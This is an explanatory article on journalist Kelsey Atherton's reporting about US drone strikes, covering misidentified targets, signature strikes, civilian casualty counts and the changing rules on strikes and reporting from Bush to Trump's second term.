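# Kelsey D. Atherton on US drone strikes and civilian casualties

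## Who is Kelsey Atherton, and what is the drone programme he writes about?

Kelsey D. Atherton is an American journalist who writes about military technology. Since 2013 he has covered the US drone strike programme, in which crews fly armed aircraft by remote control and kill suspected militants, often in countries where the United States is not openly at war. He often argues that weapons people operate and supervise still kill the wrong people, because those in charge misidentify targets and secrecy hides their mistakes. He has also reported on software that helps armed forces find targets, and he draws on the record of drone strikes to assess it.

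### Atherton's career

Atherton studied political science and history at Tulane University and graduated in 2011. According to Popular Science, the American science magazine, he joined it as a contributor on defence technology in February 2013. In his first week, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and a memo came out on targeted killing, which is a state's planned killing of people it has selected as enemies, often outside a declared battlefield. He worked for the magazine full time until September 2017, spending the last year as a staff writer.

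He also spent two years on the staff of C4ISRNET, a defence industry trade publication whose name stands for command, control, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance networks. There he produced a newsletter, Tomorrow Wars, which covered the human side of sensors and military robots more than the industry news did. His own newsletter, Wars of Future Past, is looser in form. One issue, *Duel Use*, starts with a 14-second video of a home-made carousel, built to hang under a small drone, dropping mortar rounds one after another onto bubble wrap. He has also written about autonomous weapons for The New York Times, and a long run of columns called Critical State for the public radio programme The World.

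In July 2026, Atherton's byline appeared on the Substack page of the International Policy Journal, a project of the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank. The journal's editors describe it as a home for "progressive internationalists", so his recent work appears in a publication with a declared political position. Popular Science still lists him as a regular contributor in an undated profile.

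### What "drone war" means

Counts of drones mislead because the word "drone" covers both a toy-sized quadcopter and an aircraft that can carry two 500-pound bombs. In *Beneath the Crosshairs*, Roderic Butz (2021), a US Air Force officer who spent more than six years commanding and directing drone strikes, notes that writers have claimed the American drone fleet grew from about 50 in 2000 to more than 7,000 in 2012. He adds that only 372 of the aircraft were armed types as of 2014. The strike programme depends on these armed types, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Human crews fly them and fire their weapons from a distance.

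Atherton explained the term "drone war" in *What's next for the drone war?*, an article he wrote for Popular Science in early 2017, just after Donald Trump first took office. He called it a popular name for "America's strategy of targeted killing". This is a policy of choosing people and killing them, and the United States has also carried it out with crewed jets and commandos. For example, *US Forces in Somalia*, by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, lists gunships, attack helicopters, naval bombardment and cruise missiles alongside drones.

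Atherton also writes that the Predator and the Reaper are piloted vehicles, though many weapons have some degree of autonomy. People decide where the aircraft flies, where its camera points and what its missiles hit, and the Air Force was struggling to find enough people to do this work. Larry Lewis, a researcher Atherton interviewed for the article, told him that people hear "drones" and think "killer robots", and Atherton agrees that this is a misunderstanding.

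Butz thinks well of the aircraft and blames ill-informed reporting for much of their bad reputation, but he too insists that "airplanes do not make decisions". A critic of the programme and an officer who ran part of it agree on this fact, though they differ over how reassuring it is.

### How a drone strike works

Military planners break a strike into finding a target, fixing its position and "finishing" it, which means killing the target. They then study what the strike revealed and pass it on.

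A drone strike begins with surveillance. A small team at an airfield within reach of the target area handles take-off, landing and repairs. The crew who fly the mission sit elsewhere, often in the United States, and control the aircraft over a satellite link. They include a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. According to Butz, a Reaper can stay over a single target for more than 20 hours, sending back infrared and ordinary video. It also carries radar that can image the ground and equipment that picks up radio and telephone signals.

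The crew watch the video as it arrives, and intelligence analysts compare it with intercepted calls, informants' reports and earlier footage. They try to work out who the people on the screen are, whether they belong to an armed group and whether civilians are nearby. Sometimes nobody knows the people's names, and the analysts go by behaviour alone; a strike on that basis is called a signature strike. The aircraft's endurance helps with this work. Atherton notes that a crew can follow a suspect vehicle for hours before anyone decides to fire.

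Approval comes next. Butz lists who may take part: national-level authorities, the leaders of the regional military command, lawyers, operational planners, analysts, targeting specialists and the aircrew. How far up the decision must go depends on the rules in force, which presidents have rewritten more than once.

Once the crew have permission, the pilot releases the weapon. For a laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire, the sensor operator keeps a laser pointed at the target and the missile steers towards it. The drone usually stays overhead while the crew and analysts try to work out who they have hit.

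People therefore make every judgement, while the machinery keeps the aircraft in the air, carries the video and guides the missile to a spot that a person has marked. Butz regards the long chain of people as a safeguard, "significantly more robust" than the one behind more traditional weapons. That may be true of the number of people who look at a target, but the number does not establish how good their information is. Involving more people also creates more points where one person can pass a wrong reading to the next.

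### Human in the loop and autonomous weapons

Such an arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that the weapon fires only after a person approves the target. A Reaper strike is a clear example, since the missile stays on its rail until the crew fire it. The term applies regardless of how much the person approving the strike knew about the target.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli-made Harpy, an old example, is an expendable drone that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar's emissions and dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target before launch, but nobody approves the particular radar it destroys. Weapons with more autonomy of this kind have since spread. In an article that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) republished in April 2026, Jonathan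 Horowitz treats their deployment as a fact and argues for an international ban on autonomous drones.

### From the first strike to 2024

The Predator began as a reconnaissance drone. According to Butz, it first flew on operations over Bosnia in 1995, and the United States began trying to arm it in late 1999, as the threat from al-Qaeda grew. In September 2000 an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan filmed a man whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden. On 4 September 2001, however, officials shelved a plan to strike him because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed over the budget, analysts feared what would follow if the Afghans shot a drone down, and the Hellfire missile was not yet reliable.

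A week later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Congress responded with the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which is still the programme's main legal basis. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It names no country and sets no end date. Atherton points out that successive governments have read it broadly enough to cover the Islamic State group (ISIS). Butz dates the first drone strike to 12 November 2001, in Afghanistan, and says the government had no coherent policy for such strikes at the time.

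Two organisations have carried out the strikes. The CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan, and the military's Joint Special Operations Command, which controls elite units, conducted its own strikes. Common Dreams' *Obama's Secret Wars Public Record Suggests Far Worse Reality* (2016) treats the two together as Obama's "secret wars". The command operates under US law on the armed forces and the CIA under US law on intelligence activities, though Butz holds that the 2001 authorization covers both. Outside the big ground wars, the main countries targeted were Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and The Intercept's *Drone Casualty Report Promised as U.S. Airstrike Kills 150 al Shabaab Members* (2016) adds Libya.

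George W. Bush ordered about 57 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, by Butz's figures. Barack Obama made them routine. His first two came three hours apart on 23 January 2009, three days into his presidency, in the Waziristan region of Pakistan. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counted 542 strikes by the time Obama left office, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted more than 520. In *Obama's Final Drone Strike Data*, Zenko also credits Obama with acknowledging that the programme existed, which Bush had not done.

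Lower cost and risk help explain the growth. According to RAND Corporation research cited by Butz, three drones can maintain round-the-clock cover that would otherwise take 18 to 24 F-16 fighters, and no pilot risks capture. He worries that presidents may order strikes because they are cheap and readily available, without a strategy for what should follow.

Strike figures are harder to compare after Obama because many counts no longer separate drones from other aircraft. Butz cites more than 5,500 strikes in Trump's first two years, ten times Obama's total for eight years, but does not say whether the figure covers only drones. Purkiss, a reporter on the Bureau's drone project, gives a narrower count of at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia early in Trump's first term, which is also a sharp rise. Defense One (2019) reported that operations in Somalia rose from 13 in 2016 to 38 in 2017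 and 47 in 2018, and had already reached 55 partway through 2019.

Joe Biden slowed the pace of strikes. A strike in Somalia in February 2022 was the first there since the previous August, according to the law review article *Back Again*. *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like* reports 51 strikes in the country during Biden's term, compared with 219 during Trump's first. New America, the Washington think tank that published it, has tracked the campaign for years.

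### The position in late 2026

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the pace rose again, well past its earlier peak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* counts 126 operations in Somalia in 2025, more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Dave DeCamp, news editor of the anti-war site Antiwar.com, tallies strikes from the announcements of US Africa Command, the military headquarters for the continent. His *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing* (2026) counts 106 acknowledged air strikes that year by 3 December. New America's method, which adds strikes reported only by the press, gives at least 112.

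| Period | US operations in Somalia, from New America's data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 48 | New America |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | 219 | New America |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 51 | New America |
| Trump, 2025 only | 126 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Trump, 2026 to 3 December | at least 112 | DeCamp |

These figures cover more than drone strikes, since New America's database also counts ground raids and strikes by crewed aircraft. Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War* (2026) notes that the raids set Somalia apart from Yemen and Pakistan, where the United States relied mostly on drones. Worldwide totals also mix drone strikes with other air strikes. The Washington Post's *Here's where Trump has ordered U.S. military strikes in his second term* (2026) gives 658 air and drone strikes in 2025, close to the 694 of Biden's entire term, but 2025 included an open bombing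 campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, with two carrier groups.

Since September 2025 the military has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that the attack of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed, and that the command responsible did not identify the six people killed.

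Some strikes go unclaimed. In February 2026, *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) examined reports of new American drone strikes in Yemen, which officials denied. In Puntland, in north-eastern Somalia, local media reported US strikes in early November, but Africa Command said it had launched none. The Guardian then found that the United Arab Emirates was carrying out undeclared drone strikes in the region, in coordination with the United States. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), the drones take off from an Emirati base at Bosaso airport, where officials from the CIA, Africa Command and US special operations forces share an intelligence centre. Sources told the Guardian that one strike, on 10 November, killed two men gathering frankincense.

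## What does Atherton say goes wrong when people choose the targets?

Atherton argues that a missile can hit exactly what its crew aimed at and still kill the wrong people. In *Speculative Friction*, an April 2021 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that the United States is "quite capable" of hitting the people, buildings and vehicles it intends to bomb, but that it is "much less clear" that the country is good at identifying the correct ones.

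Atherton was writing about all American bombing since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, not only drone strikes. His full phrase is the correct targets "to break an insurgency", which is a harder test than telling fighters from civilians. A strike that kills a militant still fails this test if the insurgency carries on as before. Most research addresses the narrower question of whether the dead were fighters.

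Atherton had already applied the point to drones in 2017, when he interviewed Larry Lewis for Popular Science. He accepts that drones can be more precise than other aircraft, because their crews have powerful cameras and plenty of time, but says "that's not always the case". Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the US military, told him that officials who call drones surgical look at the "platform and not process", meaning they describe what the aircraft can do and leave out how people use it.

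Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) write in *Rethinking the Drone War* that the process includes training before deployment, planning, the rules on when to fire, checks on who was hit, and the study of past mistakes. In their example from Iraq, American troops had been harming civilians in "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers fire on someone they take for a threat. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli had his forces study the causes of earlier incidents, and civilian casualties dropped significantly.

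### What Lewis's 2013 study compared

Lewis worked from classified military data on Afghanistan. According to Atherton, drone strikes there caused "10 times the casualties" of strikes by crewed aircraft. The military released only a summary of the study. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) reproduces its opening paragraph, according to which drones caused "close to the same number of civilian casualties per incident" as crewed aircraft but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement.

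An engagement is any attack, while an incident is an attack that kills or injures civilians. When an attack went wrong, then, the harm was about the same for both kinds of aircraft, but drone attacks went wrong about ten times as often. The two figures combine like this:

average casualties per attack = share of attacks that harm civilians × casualties in each harmful attack

The first factor was about ten times higher for drones and the second was about equal, so the average was about ten times higher. Atherton does not specify whether his figure is an average per attack, which would be right, or a total, which would be wrong. According to Geographical Imaginations, drones released only 5 to 6 per cent of the weapons used by aircraft in Afghanistan in the period Lewis studied. If each weapon counted as one attack, drones would have caused between 34 and 39 per cent of the casualties from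 air attacks, and crewed aircraft the rest.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, complained on the blog Duck of Minerva that many newspapers had blurred the same distinction by turning a finding about likelihood into a claim that drones kill ten times more civilians. She also objected that outsiders could not check the finding because the data and methods were secret. The summary also omits the underlying rates, so "ten times" could mean a rise from one attack in 1,000 to one in 100, or from one in 20 to one in two.

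The study covered one year, from mid-2010 to mid-2011, in a country with many American ground troops, so its ratio may not hold for Pakistan or Yemen. The summary does not show whether drones and crewed aircraft flew comparable missions. Drones also find targets for other aircraft to attack, and Geographical Imaginations asked how Lewis treated those cases. If he sorted attacks by the aircraft that fired, the figures for crewed aircraft would include some mistakes by drone crews.

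Lewis offered an explanation in an article with Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an American advocacy group. He wrote that drone operators and analysts had received limited training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time from missions, and commanders wanted more missions. In its summary of Lewis's 2014 report, CNA, the research organisation that published it, likewise blames failures in the targeting process and says the aircraft have "some desirable characteristics". This is close to Atherton's own view, though it rests on a study that the public cannot read.

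### The 2010 convoy strike

Atherton uses a February 2010 attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, which Lewis and Vavrichek analyse in their book, to show how the process fails.

Two vehicles carrying civilians were travelling in the same area as a US special operations unit. American forces believed the passengers were Taliban fighters on their way to attack the unit, and a Predator crew watching from above misread the passengers' actions as confirmation. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was also an enemy vehicle only because it was with the other two, an error Lewis and Vavrichek call "guilt by association". The crew passed their assessment to the special forces, and a US helicopter fired on all three vehicles. The Americans saw signs that they might have hit civilians only after the strike. Lewis and Vavrichek report "dozens of civilian casualties", which includes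 both dead and wounded.

Atherton's article, drawing on the book, describes the attack as "fundamentally a human failure" and blames poor communication between the drone operators, the special forces and the image analysts. In this account, no camera or missile malfunctioned. A crewed helicopter fired the weapon, but having a pilot at the scene did not prevent the attack once the drone crew's mistake had spread.

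Lewis had found in earlier work that misidentification caused most incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. American forces killed people digging drainage ditches because they seemed to be burying bombs, and killed others because their farm tools looked like weapons.

Geographical Imaginations suggests that trained drone operators misread a scene they can see so well because the video draws them into the situation of the troops they are protecting, until almost anything an Afghan does nearby looks hostile. Operators like to say that they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. This is an interpretation of one attack and would be hard to test. But it casts doubt on higher-resolution imagery, a remedy Lewis himself had recommended, because the Uruzgan crew's trouble was interpreting what they saw.

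### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, American operators in Kabul had hours to identify their target correctly. A few days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed at least 182 people, 13 of them American troops, and the operators were looking for the next attacker. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Dutch academic project, they followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours.

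The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker running errands. The Intercept (2021) reports that the operators did not know who he was and thought he was preparing a suicide bombing when he loaded water containers into his car. They fired a Hellfire missile as he drove up to his home, where three children were running out to greet him. CIVIC (2021) names the ten people who died: Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin, and five other children aged between two and seven. One of Ahmadi's children was 20, so seven of the dead were minors.

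The military first described the attack as a "righteous strike" on the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. It admitted the error on 17 September, after The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN had each investigated (Gnych and Purkiss, 2021). General Frank McKenzie, the regional commander, called it a "tragic mistake". He maintained that those responsible had acted in "earnest belief" and with "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat (Verdict, *A Tragic Mistake*, 2021).

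McKenzie's defence may well be true, and that is why it is troubling. In eight hours, the people watching did not correct their first guess, perhaps because they could make each new errand fit it. Poor communication helps explain the Uruzgan attack, but better communication would have done little in Kabul if everyone involved shared the mistaken belief.

### Signature strikes

Officials justified the Kabul attack by citing an imminent threat, but they judged an unknown man by what he did, which is close to the reasoning behind a signature strike. Atherton's 2017 article does not discuss signature strikes, but they matter to his argument because the people choosing the target in such a strike do not know whom they are about to kill.

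The Obama administration never spoke publicly about which behaviour counted. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* compiles what mostly anonymous officials told reporters between 2008 and 2013. In Pakistan the signs included assembling a car bomb, possessing explosives and running a training camp. They also included driving in a convoy like those of fugitive al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, riding towards the Afghan border with other armed men, and "consorting with known militants".

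Some of these signs are much better evidence than others. Hardly anyone builds a car bomb for innocent reasons, but armed men often travel together for innocent reasons in a region where many men own guns. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said that the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". A senior official recalled a joke that the CIA took any three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp.

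Officials replied that they relied on days of surveillance and other intelligence, and that people who seemed low-ranking could be important to a militant group. The rules in Yemen were reportedly stricter and required signs of an al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans. Experts told reporters that some strikes there seemed to target local militants anyway.

A sign that is very common among militants can still be a poor guide if many more innocent people also show it. Suppose that 1,000 groups of armed men drive through a border district in a year, and 50 of them are militants. If analysts use a pattern that matches 90 per cent of the militant groups and 10 per cent of the others, they would pick out 45 militant groups and 95 innocent ones, so about two out of three strikes would hit the wrong people.

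The numbers are invented, and analysts who combine several independent signs will do better. But outsiders cannot work out the real error rate. According to an article on Just Security, an American law and policy site, official data did not show how often signature strikes happened or what criteria were used to tell targets from civilians.

Wedding parties show how ordinary travel can look suspicious from the air. In July 2008, US forces bombed a group walking to a wedding in another village in Deh Bala, eastern Afghanistan. *Drone Case Study* (2020), from PKSOI, the US Army's peacekeeping institute, describes a strike in Yemen on a convoy taking some 60 wedding guests to the bride's village. The strike killed at least 12 people and wounded 15. Neither attack is recorded as a signature strike, but in both cases a group of people on the move was enough to mislead the Americans.

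These errors are hard to discover afterwards because a crew who think they are firing at militants will report the dead as militants, and officials count them that way. As Lewis and Vavrichek explain, overhead video is a poor way to correct these reports, and the US had few troops on the ground in Pakistan to check them. After the Deh Bala attack, a US spokesman denied that anyone but combatants had been harmed, and that denial stood until local people found and identified the bodies.

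Lewis and Vavrichek also cite a 2012 New York Times report that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. They argue that this, if true, broke with international humanitarian law, which treats people of doubtful status as civilians. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refining Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative* describes leaked assessments of 114 strikes that fit this account. The assessments list a quarter of the dead only as "other militants" and acknowledge one civilian casualty. So a low official count is weak evidence that few civilians died.

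Atherton raises the same uncertainty in his Foreign Policy article *Trump Inherited the Drone War but Ditched Accountability*, which opens with a later strike that destroyed a passenger vehicle outside Janaale, Somalia, in March 2020. He writes that it is "actively disputed" whether the strike killed "terrorists" or ordinary Somalis.

### The case for drones

Atherton grants that a crew who can watch for hours have an advantage, and some researchers think this reduces civilian deaths. In 2016 official figures seemed to show the opposite. Campaigns fought mostly with drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, appeared to have killed over 59 times as many civilians per strike as the campaign in Iraq and Syria, which mostly used crewed aircraft. The article on Just Security shows how uncertain that ratio was, since the Pentagon had so far acknowledged 55 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, while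 Airwars counted 1,595.

The article compares civilian casualties per strike from 2014 to 2016 and finds that, without the Pentagon's low count, the rate was 33 per cent higher in Iraq and Syria. It does not treat this as proof that drones are more precise, because both sets of campaigns used a mix of weapons, and a ship-launched cruise missile caused 41 of the civilian deaths in Yemen. Lewis's tenfold difference comes from another war and an earlier period, so it could also be correct.

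Ansari (2022) makes a stronger claim for drones in *Precise and Popular*. She describes a 2012 strike on the top floor of a bakery in North Waziristan that killed four al-Qaeda members, harmed no civilians and left the building standing. In July 2022, two Hellfire missiles killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on a balcony in central Kabul, again with no reported civilian deaths. She adds that from 2013 onwards nobody reported the death of a local civilian in an American drone strike in Pakistan.

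Lewis and Vavrichek also found a large improvement in Pakistan when they analysed press-based counts. Before 2008, 64 to 70 per cent of strikes there killed civilians. The share fell to about a third in 2008 and 2009, and to 13 or 14 per cent from 2010.

Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* credits the improvement to a rule that allowed a strike only with "near certainty" that no civilian would die. It estimates that the Obama administration began applying the rule in 2011, and that the rule cut civilian deaths in Pakistan from about 12 a month to one or fewer. The rate had already been falling for several years by then, so the rule cannot explain the whole improvement. Ansari also credits the newer Reaper aircraft, more analysts and linguists, better intelligence and more training for operators.

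Most of these are changes to process. The record in Pakistan is therefore evidence against the view that drones are bound to be indiscriminate, but it supports what Lewis told Atherton. The record also depends on press reports, which can repeat an official's mistake about who was killed.

Ansari also interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan's tribal belt, where most of the strikes fell, and two-thirds favoured the drone programme. One called the drone "a justice-delivering technology", because local people had no other means of resisting the Taliban. The supporters she interviewed remembered the programme's mistakes, including a 2011 strike that killed more than 40 tribesmen and local police at a jirga, a meeting of elders. But they said most strikes killed only militants.

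The Brookings researchers cite a national Pew Research Center poll in which 94 per cent of Pakistanis thought American strikes killed too many civilians. The two results are compatible, because someone can support the strikes and still think too many civilians die in them. Ansari sought out people from varied backgrounds, but no one can establish what the whole tribal belt thought from 116 interviews. Still, in those interviews, some people living under the drones trusted the targeting more than distant critics did.

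### Harm that death counts miss

Both sides of this argument measure harm mainly in casualties. In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) instead measured how many people fled. They used records of more than 12 billion calls and texts from a large Yemeni phone company, covering about six million subscribers between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record shows which phone masts handled the call, and so roughly where the caller was.

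The researchers matched these records to 74 American drone strikes. They counted subscribers as exposed if they made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened, and compared their movements before and after. On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled 24 per cent further than usual, an extra 6.5 kilometres on average. About 4,500 of them, or roughly one in twenty, left the area for at least a day. Half of those who left returned within five days, but more than 1,000 were still away after a month.

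About 90 per cent of the strikes had no reported civilian casualties. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, in which the researchers explain their work to military readers, gives the example of a March 2012 strike on Khanfar Mountain, near the town of Ja'ar. It killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, according to press reports, no civilians. Within 24 hours, about one in twenty nearby civilians had left.

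For comparison, the team looked at five other violent events in Yemen, including bombings and a gun attack. These displaced 1.7 per cent of the people exposed to them, and nobody stayed away for more than 30 days. Because the comparison covers only five events, the claim that drones displace more people than other violence is less certain than the finding that drones displace people. The researchers suspect that people fled because they feared another strike without warning, but they can't confirm this from phone records.

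The totals are probably too low, because the team had to leave out 34 strikes in rural areas without phone coverage and about half of Yemeni adults were not in the data. Some of those who fled may have been militants, though 97 per cent of the displaced went to government-held territory, where al-Qaeda fighters were unlikely to seek refuge.

Bertolotti and colleagues also found that strikes that killed more civilians drove more people away. A strike that killed ten civilians led to about 41 more long-term departures than one that killed none. Choosing targets more carefully would therefore reduce displacement, but people also fled after strikes in which the only reported deaths were those of the targeted militants.

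## What does Atherton say about secrecy, and what has become of the reporting rules?

Atherton wrote in Foreign Policy in May 2020 that under Trump an already "opaque and murderous" set of rules on targeted killing had become "even more widely applied, and ever less accountable". The published record supports most of this claim, although strikes in Somalia began increasing under Obama.

### The Janaale strike

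Atherton opens with a US strike on 10 March 2020 near Janaale, a town about 60 miles south of Mogadishu, the Somali capital. That day US Africa Command (AFRICOM, 2020) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" from the militant group al-Shabaab and, by its first assessment, had injured no civilians. It added that it knew of social media reports alleging otherwise.

Sperber and Turse (2020), in *U.S airstrike in Somalia killed two civilians, relatives say*, spoke to a Janaale resident whose 13-year-old son was riding to school in a minibus taxi when the missile hit it. Relatives and a Somali lawmaker said an elderly man had also died. The World's *Killed by drones* (2020) tells of Waadhoor, whose father died on the minibus. When his younger brother rang with the news, Waadhoor refused to believe it and told his brother to find out more.

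Militants may also have been on the minibus, but the command's count does not allow for a schoolboy. The command was still reviewing the strike in May, when Atherton's article came out.

An earlier strike in Somalia shows how slowly the official account can change. On 1 April 2018 American operators hit a vehicle near El Burr, and the next day the command announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, the operators had missed a woman named Luul and her four-year-old child, Mariam. They fired a second missile at what the investigation file calls a lone survivor running from the vehicle, killing both Luul and Mariam.

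The command later acknowledged those two deaths. In 2025, after civil society groups sent it new information, it reassessed the strike and accepted that a teenage boy had also been a civilian, bringing the official civilian toll to three, up from zero seven years earlier. The correction appears in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

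### How the strike rules changed

Atherton complained in Popular Science in 2017 that secrecy around much of the drone war made it hard for outsiders to learn its rules. Obama approved his main rules, the Presidential Policy Guidance, in May 2013, but the public could not read them until August 2016. Atherton described their release as part of a broader move towards transparency. The American Civil Liberties Union says they became public only because it went to court, which suggests that Atherton gave the administration too much credit.

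| Date | Rule | What it required | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance | Outside areas of active hostilities, a target who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" and "near certainty" that no civilian would die | Trump replaced it in 2017 |
| July 2016 | Obama's Executive Order 13732 | Good practice in protecting civilians, and a yearly public count of strikes and deaths | Trump revoked the count in 2019 and kept the rest |
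| 2017 | Trump's Principles, Standards, and Procedures | Looser limits on targets, with more decisions left to commanders | In force again since 30 January 2025 |
| 2017 | Section 1057 of the annual defence law | A yearly Pentagon report on civilian casualties | In force |
| October 2022 | Biden's Presidential Policy Memorandum | The president's approval and "near certainty", outside Iraq and Syria | Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025 |
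| 2022 and 2023 | Civilian harm action plan, then Instruction 3000.17 | Standard ways to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm | The instruction stands, but most of the staff have gone |

The government applies looser strike rules in "areas of active hostilities", its label for places it treats as war zones. In 2016 these were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Under the 2013 guidance, proposed strikes elsewhere went through committees of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and in some cases to the president himself. Common Dreams (2016) objected that this process made targeted killing outside war zones look normal and did nothing to settle concerns about whom the government chose to kill.

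Larry Lewis, the civilian casualties researcher, told Atherton in early 2017 that he expected the new administration to have "an increased appetite for risk". He was right about the rules. That October The New York Times reported that Trump had approved new ones. Human Rights Watch (2017) said they dropped the requirement of a "continuing, imminent threat". Two former Obama officials wrote in *Trump’s Secret War on Terror* (Government Executive, 2018) that the policy also gave lower-level commanders responsibility for operations outside war zones and lowered the threshold for a strike.

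The administration neither confirmed nor denied the change at the time. The new rules also applied in more places than Obama's, covering everywhere outside the United States, including war zones, according to the ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*. Atherton's phrase "more widely applied" is therefore accurate regardless of the number of strikes.

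### Official and independent death counts

The White House's *Executive Order 13732* (2016) required the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to publish a yearly report on strikes against terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities. The report, due by 1 May, had to give the number of strikes, the number of combatants and non-combatants killed, and general reasons why official figures differed from those of outside groups.

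The director's office, ODNI, released its first count on the day Obama signed the order. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reports that 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that strikes killed between 380 and 801 civilians in the same period, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. ODNI acknowledged that outside estimates ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900, so even the lowest was well above the government's highest figure.

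Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, also found more strikes. Using averages from three monitoring groups, he counted 528 under Obama by 1 July 2016. The extra six months explain some of the difference, but the government counted only 53 strikes in all of 2016 (ODNI, *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes*, 2017).

Much of the gap in civilian deaths could come from how officials classify the dead. With the lower figure in each official range, the civilian share is:

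64 ÷ (64 + 2,372) = 2.6 per cent

Suppose that a tenth of those combatants, 237 people, were really civilians. The number of dead stays the same, but the share becomes:

(64 + 237) ÷ (64 + 2,372) = 12.4 per cent

If about 13 per cent of the people officials counted as combatants were civilians, correcting the mistake would raise the civilian total to the Bureau's lower estimate of 380. A fairly small error would be enough to explain the difference, but the calculation does not prove that officials made one.

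Critics blame the reported practice of counting military-age men as militants. Grossman (2019), in *Trump Cancels Drone Strike Civilian Casualty Report*, states the practice as fact. ODNI denied it in a footnote to the first count, saying that military-age men may be non-combatants and that analysts do not count everyone near a target as a combatant. It also said that its non-combatant range included people whose status analysts had too little evidence to judge.

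If analysts followed that second rule, they gave the dead the benefit of the doubt, the reverse of the practice Grossman describes. The two accounts may refer to different years, since ODNI also said its review methods had "evolved over time". Nobody outside government can tell from the count which practice analysts followed, or when, because it gives no dates, places or names.

ODNI argued that its figures were better than outside ones because analysts could combine video, intercepted signals, informants and local officials' accounts. It added that outside groups relied partly on local media, where militants might plant false stories. The concern about militants is fair, but Lewis and Vavrichek's warning about overhead video applies to the government's reviews too.

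Atherton cites New York Times reporting that members of Talon Anvil, a secret American unit that directed strikes against the Islamic State group in Syria, turned drone cameras away from targets shortly before a strike. This left investigators with little video to review and less chance of finding out who was there. ODNI's count would not have included deaths from the unit's strikes anyway, because Syria was an area of active hostilities. Deaths from the 2010 Uruzgan attack in Afghanistan would have been left out for the same reason.

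### The end of the annual count

Fortune (2019) reported that the Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline for the next count. On 6 March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement, so the count for 2016 was the last under Obama's order.

The White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) cited section 1057, which already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year. A National Security Council spokesman called the Obama-era requirement "superfluous" and said it distracted intelligence staff, according to PBS's *How Trump changed the Obama-era rule on reporting civilian airstrike deaths* (2019). In a letter to Congress, Trump wrote that the Pentagon's report was "more comprehensive in certain ways" because Obama's covered fewer places and fewer kinds of operation.

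The Pentagon report also usefully lists the date and place of each incident in which the military accepts that it harmed civilians. But it leaves out strikes by the CIA, which had run the campaign in Pakistan. Section 1057 does not apply to the agency's strikes, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2019) pointed out.

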